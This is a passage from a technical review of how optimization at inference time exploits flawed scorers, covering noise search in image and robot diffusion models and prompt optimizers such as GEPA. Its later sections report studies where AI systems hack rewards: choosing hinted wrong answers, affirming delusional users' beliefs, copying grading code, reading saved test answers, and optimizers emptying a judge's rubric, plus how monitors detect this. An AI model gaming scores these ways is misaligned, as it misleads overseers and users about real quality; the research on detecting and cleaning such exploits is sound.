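*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes noise search as tilting the noise distribution towards high-scoring regions. If the tilt is exponential, with weights exp(r(M(z))/β), the pictures follow exactly the reweighted distribution that Korbak and colleagues derived for penalized training. The noise's divergence from its original distribution then equals the pictures' divergence from theirs, so it makes no difference whether the engineer limits the noise or the pictures. The dispute arises only because most methods search for one best vector, whose divergence from a Gaussian is infinite.

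### What MIRA achieved

Zhai and colleagues ran 50 optimization steps per picture, each of which included a full generation of 100 denoising steps. Like Tang and colleagues, they optimized the noise at every denoising step. The table gives results for the 45 animal prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the Aesthetic Score as the target. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | GPT-4o preferred it to the ordinary picture |
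|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 samples | 6.111 | 24.07 | 55.6% |
| Direct Noise Optimization | 9.044 | 22.96 | 42.2% |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 25.96 | 60.0% |

In a survey, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's pictures to those from Direct Noise Optimization 80.3% of the time. On the larger model Stable Diffusion XL, with HPS v2 as the target, the figure was 55.75%. The smaller margin may be due to the better generator or to the scorer, since HPS v2, unlike the Aesthetic Score, takes the prompt into account.

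MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score by less than 0.3 points, while picking the best of 50 samples raised it by more than 0.7. With 45 prompts, a 60% preference rate over ordinary pictures could also be due to chance. When Zhai and colleagues limited MIRA to the computing time best-of-50 needed, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's picture in 53% of pairs. The results were much clearer for brightness and darkness, where GPT-4o preferred MIRA's picture to the ordinary one about 90% of the time.

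The survey compared MIRA with Direct Noise Optimization, which had probably exploited the scorer, so a picture that had barely changed might also have won often. That can't fully explain MIRA's result, because GPT-4o chose MIRA's picture over Direct Noise Optimization's 80% of the time, but chose the ordinary picture over it only 58% of the time.

### Does MIRA's penalty compare pictures?

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two distributions of pictures directly, so MIRA substitutes

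β × (S₀ − S), where S = Σ σ_t² × ‖s(x_t)‖²

Here s(x_t) is the gradient of the log-probability of a denoising step's result, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. Zhai and colleagues' derivation treats each step as Gaussian with mean μ_t, so s is about −(x_t − μ_t)/σ_t². Since x_t − μ_t is σ_t times the noise added at that step, each term in S is the squared length of that noise, and the supposed limit on the output actually measures the input.

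It is also a poor measure of divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, but S₀ − S is negative whenever the optimized noise is longer than the original. The algorithm treats S₀ as a constant, so the original picture has no effect on the direction of the search, and the term only rewards longer noise. With 100 steps of 16,384 numbers and β = 0.2, making all the noise 1% longer would improve the objective by about 6,600 points, far more than any possible gain in Aesthetic Score.

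The pictures don't show the damage this would cause, so the experiments may have calculated S from the network's noise predictions. That version might make the search less likely to leave a hidden pattern in the noise, but it wouldn't compare the new picture with the old one either, and very different pictures can have the same S.

MIRA's pictures did stay close to ordinary ones in practice, even though the derivation doesn't explain why. Zhai and colleagues compared each method's results with 900 ordinary pictures using CMMD, a separate measure of the distance between sets of images. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for Direct Noise Optimization.

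A fair test would compare the two methods at the same score, such as by stopping Direct Noise Optimization once it reached 5.646. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping preserves the match with the prompt but gives a lower score. In weight training, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty mostly delayed exploits. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar exploits when they reached similar rewards. *GARDO* (2025), also on weight training, reports that applying a penalty to only the roughly 10% of samples with the most uncertain scores was enough to prevent exploits. These findings are compatible if a general limit on change only delays exploitation, while a limit aimed at the scorer's likely errors prevents it.

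Another option is to correct the image during generation. In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly move the sample along the scorer's gradient, then add noise and denoise it again, which draws it back towards the kind of data the model learned. They prove that this samples from the model's distribution multiplied by a power of the score, but only in the limit of infinitely many denoising steps.

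### Searching without leaving ordinary noise

Best-of-n sampling over noise avoids unusual vectors. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared this random search with a local search, which tries a few small changes to one noise vector, moves to the best and repeats. They call a scorer a "verifier" and use "verifier hacking" to describe a search overfitting a verifier's biases.

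The first experiments used classifiers to choose noise for ImageNet pictures. As random search continued, precision rose but recall fell, and FID eventually got worse. Each picture was realistic, but the set became less varied, much as it does with strong guidance. Local search reduced this problem because each search stayed near its own random start. Following the gradient, with the noise rescaled to its normal length after every step, had no clear advantage over local search, even though it required more computation.

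The text-to-image experiment used the generator FLUX.1-dev on 200 varied prompts, with enough computation for about 96 candidates per prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the results from 0 to 100.

| Scorer guiding the search | Search | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | Random | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.04 |
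| Aesthetic Score | Local | 6.33 | 0.69 | 85.90 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.15 |
| CLIPScore | Local | 5.72 | 0.81 | 85.48 |
| Three scorers combined | Random | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.18 |
| Three scorers combined | Local | 5.99 | 0.77 | 87.25 |

Choosing pictures for beauty made them match their prompts slightly worse, and choosing them for CLIPScore made them less attractive. Gemini's grade still rose in every case, so these searches seem to have improved the pictures overall. Random search also got better grades than local search, which suggests local search had optimized less.

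Ordinary noise doesn't protect against a scorer that ignores part of the task. On a test of whether objects have the textures the prompt specifies, selecting by Aesthetic Score lowered accuracy from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting by ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, raised it to 0.736.

The same problem occurs in generators that have no starting noise vector. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) searched over the discrete tokens that a model generates to build a picture. Their most thorough search for a high Aesthetic Score raised it from 6.06 to 7.75, while CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

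### Several scorers and a short search

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, combine several protections. Their method maximizes a weighted sum of four scorers (HPS v2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP) plus a term for the length of the noise:

K(z) = (d − 1) × log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

This is the logarithm of the length distribution described earlier. For 16,384 numbers, a vector 2 units too long or too short loses about 4 points, so the length stays near 128. But the term depends only on length, so the vector of ones gets almost the highest possible value.

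The search also clips large gradients and stops after at most 50 steps. It uses generators that make a picture in one step, which keeps the gradient stable and reduces the time per picture to 20 to 50 seconds. Eyring and colleagues say they don't want the best possible noise, because it could be an adversarial example for the scorers.

One demonstration optimized the noise to maximize a single color channel and minimize the other two. A solid red or blue image would have scored highest, but the search first recolored the car in the picture and then began to change the background. This fits the view that a frozen model limits exploits, although a longer search might have gone further.

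People preferred ReNO's pictures to those of Stable Diffusion XL nearly twice as often as the reverse. Scores on two tests of how accurately pictures follow complex prompts also rose, in some cases by more than 20%. These gains are better evidence of real improvement than a higher aesthetic score, because the tests check specific details such as objects and their colors. The results don't show which of the protections mattered most. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) uses ReNO's search to find noise that brings back content developers had trained a model to forget, then trains the model on that noise.

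### Choosing a robot's noise

Diffusion models that control robots, called diffusion policies, also start from noise. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) keeps such a policy frozen and trains a small second network to choose its noise. In each situation, the second network picks the noise, the frozen policy turns that noise into an action, and the robot carries it out. The training treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so it needs no access to the policy's weights or gradients. In some cases, the success rate rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts.

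Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that the policy reliably imitates its human demonstrators only when the noise is Gaussian. With other noise, it may do something no demonstrator did. This is less dangerous for robots than for image generation because the reward comes from the robot's actual attempts at the task. The method learns to predict which noise will work, but if it overrates some noise, the robot fails and the next update corrects the prediction. An exploit is still possible if the definition of success leaves something out, such as damage to nearby objects.

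*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that the steering method fails when applied directly to large robot models that plan many movements at once. Its users instead repeat one short piece of noise across the whole plan, which is unlike the noise in training. Tang and colleagues got a poor picture when they repeated a quarter of a noise vector four times. Robots can tolerate such noise better because the search keeps only choices that work in practice. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* proposes finding a single full-size noise vector and using it in every situation. *OGPO* (2026) describes a variant of the steering method that also imitates choices from successful runs, so it stays close to what has worked rather than to a Gaussian.

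### Which constraint stops which failure

| Failure | Limiting the noise | Limiting change in the picture | Adding a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual noise makes the generator malfunction | Helps if the test detects the pattern | Helps, because the result looks unlike ordinary pictures | Helps only if the scorer can rate strange pictures |
| The scorer overrates an ordinary-looking picture | Doesn't help, because ordinary noise can produce it | Helps little | Helps if the new scorer has different errors |
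| The scorer ignores part of the request | Doesn't help if ordinary pictures sometimes leave that part out | Helps if the original picture included it | Helps if the new scorer checks that part |
| The pictures become too similar to one another | Helps if each search stays near its own random start | Helps if the original pictures were varied | Doesn't help if the scorer rates each picture separately |

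Limiting the noise worked well for the black duck, which had turned white mainly because the noise had become unusual. MIRA kept the picture close to the original, so it could preserve the fly but couldn't add one if the original lacked it.

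## Readable optimized prompts compared with trained weights

If a prompt search finds an exploit, a person may be able to spot it in the text and delete it. That isn't possible when training has stored the exploit in a model's weights, and nobody can tell what a noise vector will do by looking at it. Prompts written by a language model are usually readable, but token search often produces gibberish.

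### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimizer in which a language model reads earlier attempts at a task and rewrites the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop with six steps:

1. Put the starting prompt in a pool of candidates and score it on a set of validation tasks.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
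3. Record the model's reasoning, output and score for each attempt, along with any text the scorer produced, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Give these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the validation tasks.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average validation score.

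If a system uses several prompts, GEPA revises them in rotation. Step 4 gives GEPA much more information than a score alone. For example, an error message may show why a program failed, which a score of zero doesn't.

GEPA doesn't always revise the candidate with the best average. It drops any candidate that another one equals or beats on every validation task and beats on at least one. It then picks among those with the top score on at least one task:

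P(pick candidate k) = n_k / Σ n_j

Here n_k is the number of validation tasks on which candidate k has the top score, and the sum runs over the remaining candidates. Suppose one prompt is best on three tasks and another is best on the fourth, which the first fails. GEPA picks the second prompt a quarter of the time, even if its average is poor, because it may contain an idea the first lacks. On four tasks with the language model Qwen3 8B, selecting prompts this way raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best candidate raised it by 6.1.

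If the scorer is flawed, the same rule can keep a prompt in the pool that exploits the flaw on one kind of task, even if the prompt does badly on everything else. Later revisions can then build on that prompt.

### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B.

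| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
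| AIME 2025 (contest math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks, although its leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math were small. It used most of its attempts to score candidates on the validation tasks, so revising the prompts took even fewer.

The comparison doesn't show that prompts are generally better to optimize than weights. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 attempts, which suggests that this training setup suited the task badly. GRPO also learned from scores alone, while GEPA read the scorer's comments. Richer feedback may improve a search whether it changes prompts or weights, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes. The same paper cites Chang and Chen (2026), who got competitive results from a simpler prompt search and found that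 GRPO did better on some tasks. In *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), prompt optimization was competitive with fine-tuning on preferences, but the two methods didn't have equal budgets.

Much of GEPA's improvement is probably real. The prompts it wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 when GEPA was run on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The example prompt for HotpotQA contains sensible advice, such as searching for documents that the first search missed.

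Part of a gain can also come from the format of the answers. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 math problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt asked for exact values instead of decimals and for multiple-choice letters in a particular notation, which turned near misses into exact matches. Someone who only cares about the mathematics could call that part of the gain a harmless exploit. The prompt also cut the average response time from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds, which is useful regardless of how the answers are formatted.

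Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. Other prompt optimizers work from preferences, including PrefPO, which *RLPE* (2026) describes as revising prompts according to pairwise preferences between outputs. Such a search can only be as good as the preferences, so preferring an output that is merely more appealing can steer the prompt in the wrong direction.

### Three tasks with exploitable scores

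In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks with frozen weights, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompt revisions. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning on the same scores.

The first task, Hinted MMLU, uses multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a black square next to it or a piece of grading code. The model earns a point on those questions only by choosing the hinted answer, and on the rest by choosing the right one. The researchers tested six kinds of hint separately.

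In Targeted Sycophancy, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, such as whether the new streetlights are there to watch them. Summaries of earlier conversations show whether the user follows AI advice blindly or checks it. The score measures how far the model agrees with the delusion if the user is trusting, and how reasonable its reply is if the user is skeptical, based on features such as empathy, a realistic explanation and a suggestion to talk to someone.

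In Word Chain, the model writes a chain of words in which each pair of neighbors belongs to a set phrase, as "fast" and "food" do. A two-word chain scores 1, each extra word lowers the score by 0.1, and an invalid link reduces it to zero. The model also has to list reasons its links might be invalid. GPT-5 mini reads those reasons before judging the links, so an honest list can lower the score.

Biddulph and Carroll measured true quality with a "true reward" from 0 to 1. In Hinted MMLU, it counts correct answers to all questions. In Targeted Sycophancy, it applies the reasonable criteria to every user. In Word Chain, it averages the chain's score with all commentary removed and a second score, which is 1 if the response contains genuine self-criticism and 0 if it doesn't.

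The hacking rate is the share of responses that use the exploit when it is available. The exploit is giving the hinted wrong answer, agreeing with a trusting user's delusion, or leaving out genuine self-criticism. The table shows results for the highest-scoring prompts.

| Task | Score | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (one prompt for each kind of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
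| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

For the black-square hint, the prompt's first rule was to choose any option with a square, whatever the question. The model did so every time and answered about 78% of the other questions correctly. Its score was (1.00 + 0.78)/2, or 0.89, and its true reward was (0 + 0.78)/2, or 0.39. Freezing the weights gave little protection here, because the model could follow a one-line instruction to exploit the score.

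### Where the exploit appears in writing

The main question was whether GPT-5, acting as a monitor, could find the exploit in text. It read each optimized prompt and decided whether the prompt described the exploit. For the trained models, it read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Biddulph and Carroll counted only cases in which the model had used the exploit.

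On all three tasks, among models that hacked often, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The gap was largest in Word Chain, where, at hacking rates above 60%, the monitor found the exploit in 93% of cases when it read prompts from runs that had asked for hacks, and in 1% when it read the trained models' reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, it found the exploit in 45% of cases when it read the reasoning of the trained models that hacked most.

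The task design favored prompts over reasoning as a way to reveal exploits. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, so the trained models didn't have to mention them, but a frozen model usually has to learn the exploit from its prompt. For complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, Biddulph and Carroll expect reasoning to be about as revealing as prompts.

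Most runs also instructed the optimizing model to look for hacks, which could explain why the prompts described them. In Hinted MMLU, the results were nearly the same without that instruction. On each of the other two tasks, only one run without it exceeded a 60% hacking rate. In the Word Chain run that did, the monitor found the exploit in only 32% of cases, well above 1% but far below 93%.

The monitor seems fairly reliable. The automated labels, including those from the judges that detected hacking, matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 93% of the time. When Claude Opus 5 repeated the monitor's work, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4.2% of the prompts and 18.0% of the reasoning texts. Reasoning is harder to classify because a model may argue for a hinted answer without mentioning that it used the hint. If Claude were always right, the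 45% for Targeted Sycophancy would rise to about 75%, and the gap would be smaller but still there.

A description of an exploit doesn't prove that the exploit works. In Hinted MMLU, the monitor flagged 30 of the 56 prompts with hacking rates of 20% or less. Most of these false alarms involved hints that presented an answer as one the model had already given. The optimized prompt said to repeat that answer, but the user's message asked the model not to rely on it, and Qwen3-30B-A3B didn't consistently follow the prompt over the user's message. The frozen model limited the exploit only because these instructions conflicted. In one test, deleting the user's request raised the score from 0.69 to 0.87.

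An exploit can be hard to spot among the useless instructions in a long prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro try deleting different combinations of passages, keeping the versions with the best trade-off between length and score. On every task, prompts could be cut to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of their score, and the exploit was still visible. The passages that remain after this shortening are more likely to matter.

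### Cleaning a prompt

Once someone has found the exploit, they can remove it by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitization. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the exploit and had it delete every instruction likely to cause that behavior and keep the rest. On all three tasks, the hacking rate fell and the true reward rose.

The exact figures for Word Chain also show how much the cleaning depends on knowing what to look for. In the last row, Gemini got only a general definition of exploiting a score.

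| Word Chain prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Cleaned with a description of the exploit | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Cleaned with a general definition | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The general definition worked about as well as the specific one on the other two tasks. In Word Chain, Gemini left in instructions such as one against including a critique, because it didn't know that every user would ask for a critique. A person who knew the task would probably have noticed the conflict.

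The drop in hacking accounts for all of the rise in true reward. Half of the true reward is the share of responses with genuine self-criticism, which is exactly 1 minus the hacking rate. Cutting the hacking rate from 47.0% to 24.7% therefore adds 0.11 to the true reward, slightly more than the whole increase. Cleaning made genuine self-criticism more common but didn't improve the chains, whose implied score fell slightly, from about 0.25 to 0.23.

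One cleaned prompt still appears to contain a second exploit. The task defines a set phrase as one whose meaning doesn't follow fully from its words, such as "beat around the bush". Yet the cleaned prompt recommends linking words through "the" or "of", and describes ordinary combinations such as "the car" as acceptable and high-scoring. Gemini didn't need to delete this advice because the definition of hacking covered only missing self-criticism. The true reward might not reveal the problem either, because the same GPT-5 mini judge rates the links after the commentary is removed.

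Sometimes cleaning leaves little of the prompt. One short prompt for Hinted MMLU had an instruction to follow any grading code and another about the answer format, and only the format instruction was left after cleaning. It may still help, since an answer in the wrong format scores zero, but it gives no advice on answering correctly.

Removing a line from the prompt can also switch off an exploit in trained weights, if training has tied the exploit to that line. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on number puzzles with a prompt that described a loophole in the checking program. The models used the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never when the description was removed. The trained weights still contain the behavior, though, and a similar line might bring it back. When only the prompt is optimized, the model's weights don't change, so removing the line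 leaves nothing new in them.

### What training found that prompts missed

On two of Biddulph and Carroll's three tasks, no optimized prompt fully matched the trained models' score. Training needed about 20 to 160 times as many calls to Qwen3-30B-A3B as prompt optimization to reach its scores. An engineer looking for flaws in a score can therefore optimize a prompt with GEPA first, using far fewer calls, but if the prompt exploits no flaw, training might still find one.

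One reason is that the optimizing models seemed reluctant to suggest hacks, probably because their developers had trained them to avoid harmful behavior. Biddulph and Carroll added a paragraph explaining that the setting was simulated and that the results would help fix flaws in the score. This raised the average score in Hinted MMLU by 0.060. The average also rose by 0.045 in Targeted Sycophancy and 0.059 in Word Chain, but these increases could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests.

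Prompt optimization offers weak protection against exploits because a model that has some objection to the exploit must write it down, a step that reinforcement learning lacks. This protection comes from the optimizing model rather than the prompt format, and adding one paragraph weakened it.

The other remedy was to give GEPA a trained model's answers to the same questions. In Word Chain, these examples raised the score by 0.177. Adding the trained model's reasoning didn't help significantly on any task. The method turns some of what a model learned in training into readable instructions, which could help engineers find out what a reward actually encourages. It can't reveal strategies that the optimizing model doesn't identify or can't describe.

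*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares training with prompting more directly, in a search for legal and institutional loopholes. The researchers built 72 simulated settings: 32 based on real rules whose loopholes later reforms closed, 20 with planted loopholes, and 20 that retell the planted cases in fictional worlds. Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan. Gemini 3 Flash translates the plan into actions, simulates the consequences and calculates a score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule against it to the next prompt.

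Each method had the same number of attempts. Best-of-n made all its attempts at once, without the added rules. IterPrompt gave the frozen model the growing list of rules, and EvoPrompt used a language model to combine and vary earlier candidates. The table shows the percentage of known fixes for which each method found the matching loophole.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
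|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| IterPrompt | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Training found the most loopholes in the real rules, but EvoPrompt did slightly better on the planted ones, and both best-of-n and EvoPrompt did clearly better than training on the fictional versions. The results therefore don't support a general rule that training finds more exploits. They also don't include GEPA, which might have done better than the prompting methods in the table.

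Liu and colleagues also report a 25-fold gap between training and prompting, based on the highest scores in one setting about social media engagement, where IterPrompt peaked at 720. A single high-scoring plan could produce that gap, so it doesn't show how many loopholes each method found. Across all the real rules, training found about 1.4 times as many of the known loopholes as IterPrompt and 1.1 times as many as best-of-n.

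The plans were readable even when they came from trained weights. One plan for buying airline tickets advised booking a cheaper flight connecting through the traveler's real destination, skipping the last leg and taking only carry-on luggage. It matched nine of the ten known fixes in that setting. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to check its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average. A monitor can read a clearly written plan and still fail to recognize that it defeats the purpose of a rule.

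Closing one loophole often led to a subtler version of it. In runs of 100 rounds, some later plans used the same trick but fitted the wording of the new rules better. An engineer who removes an exploit from a prompt and then resumes the search with the same scorer could see this too, since the exploit would still raise the score.

### Exploits in working systems

The tasks in these experiments had known flaws, but Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes failures that turned up over months of running prompt optimizers on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In the case described earlier, explanations picked up the judge's vocabulary but the system got no better at finding defects. The optimizer had made the model begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms, although nobody had pointed the optimizer towards them.

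The reported pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but none of the listed test sets has a size that could produce both figures, so they may not cover the same cases. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though the exploit was easy to see in the prompt.

Another optimizer was supposed to make a judge's ratings of code agree better with human ratings. It replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without ratings, and the program that read its output recorded every missing rating as 3 out of 5. Because the judge had previously been too generous, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty guide. A person found the problem by reading the prompt, and no comparison of scores would have revealed it.

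Corrupted feedback can damage a prompt even if the judge works correctly. In a third case, a data-processing error had labeled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The model correctly objected to the missing clauses, and the judge marked the objection as wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Someone reading only the new prompt might not notice, because nothing suspicious had been added, but comparing it with the old prompt would show the deletion.

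Prompts can overfit a small sample as well. Wahi's team tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until 80% of its ratings matched the reference ratings. On all 54 directories, 51.9% matched. If the same 12 of the original 15 matched again, the match rate on the other 39 was 41%. Models produced the reference ratings for those 39, so some of the difference may come from those ratings rather than overfitting.

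Wahi responded with a system that puts each proposed edit through several checks before applying it to the working prompt. A program rejects edits that break fixed rules, a language model judges whether the remaining ones look sensible, and a new test run determines whether each edit stays. In about 50 rounds, the language model approved six edits that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

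On the largest test set, an accepted edit raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and repeating an unchanged test could shift the result by one case. All of Wahi's figures come from single runs with one family of models, so they show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

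### When the text doesn't give the exploit away

Readable prompts didn't prevent exploits in any of these systems. Reading the prompt often revealed the exploit, but only when the prompt had introduced the behavior. If a frozen model already behaves in a way the scorer overrates, the optimized prompt can score well without an instruction to behave that way.

Biddulph and Carroll encountered this in an earlier version of Word Chain, which asked the model to assess its links critically but didn't explicitly require a list of flaws. Qwen3-30B-A3B rarely criticized its own answers under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to discourage criticism, and reading them would not have revealed the problem. In the final versions of Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, the model also sometimes hacked before optimization, but the optimized prompts still usually described the exploit because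 more hacking earned a higher score. An engineer can check for exploits that the optimized prompt wouldn't reveal by measuring the model's behavior under the starting prompt before optimization.

A prompt can also cause an exploit indirectly. After cleaning, some prompts kept passages that encouraged hacking, though less than before. One described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the model copied answers from grading code more often. Another recommended words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience. In the earlier Word Chain task, some prompts banned weak links while requiring three-word chains. The model usually gave a three-word chain with a weak link without saying the link was weak. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would find most such passages odd enough to remove.

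Reading a prompt may not reveal its effect if the prompt was designed to mislead. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to search for instructions that made a model worse at math without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A reader would see that the trivia was irrelevant but could hardly predict that it would have this effect.

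Even a sensible rule can result from overfitting. Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length. A limit taken from a professional standard should also apply to new contracts, but one the optimizer inferred from three failed test cases may not. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a reader needs to know where the rule came from.

Some tests don't require interpreting the text. In one of Wahi's early systems, models with access to files found saved answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. Without that access, they passed 68.1%. One of the 47 cases had a faulty official answer that treated an ordinary period as a serious legal violation, so no honest analysis could have passed it. Wahi now adds impossible cases like this on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.
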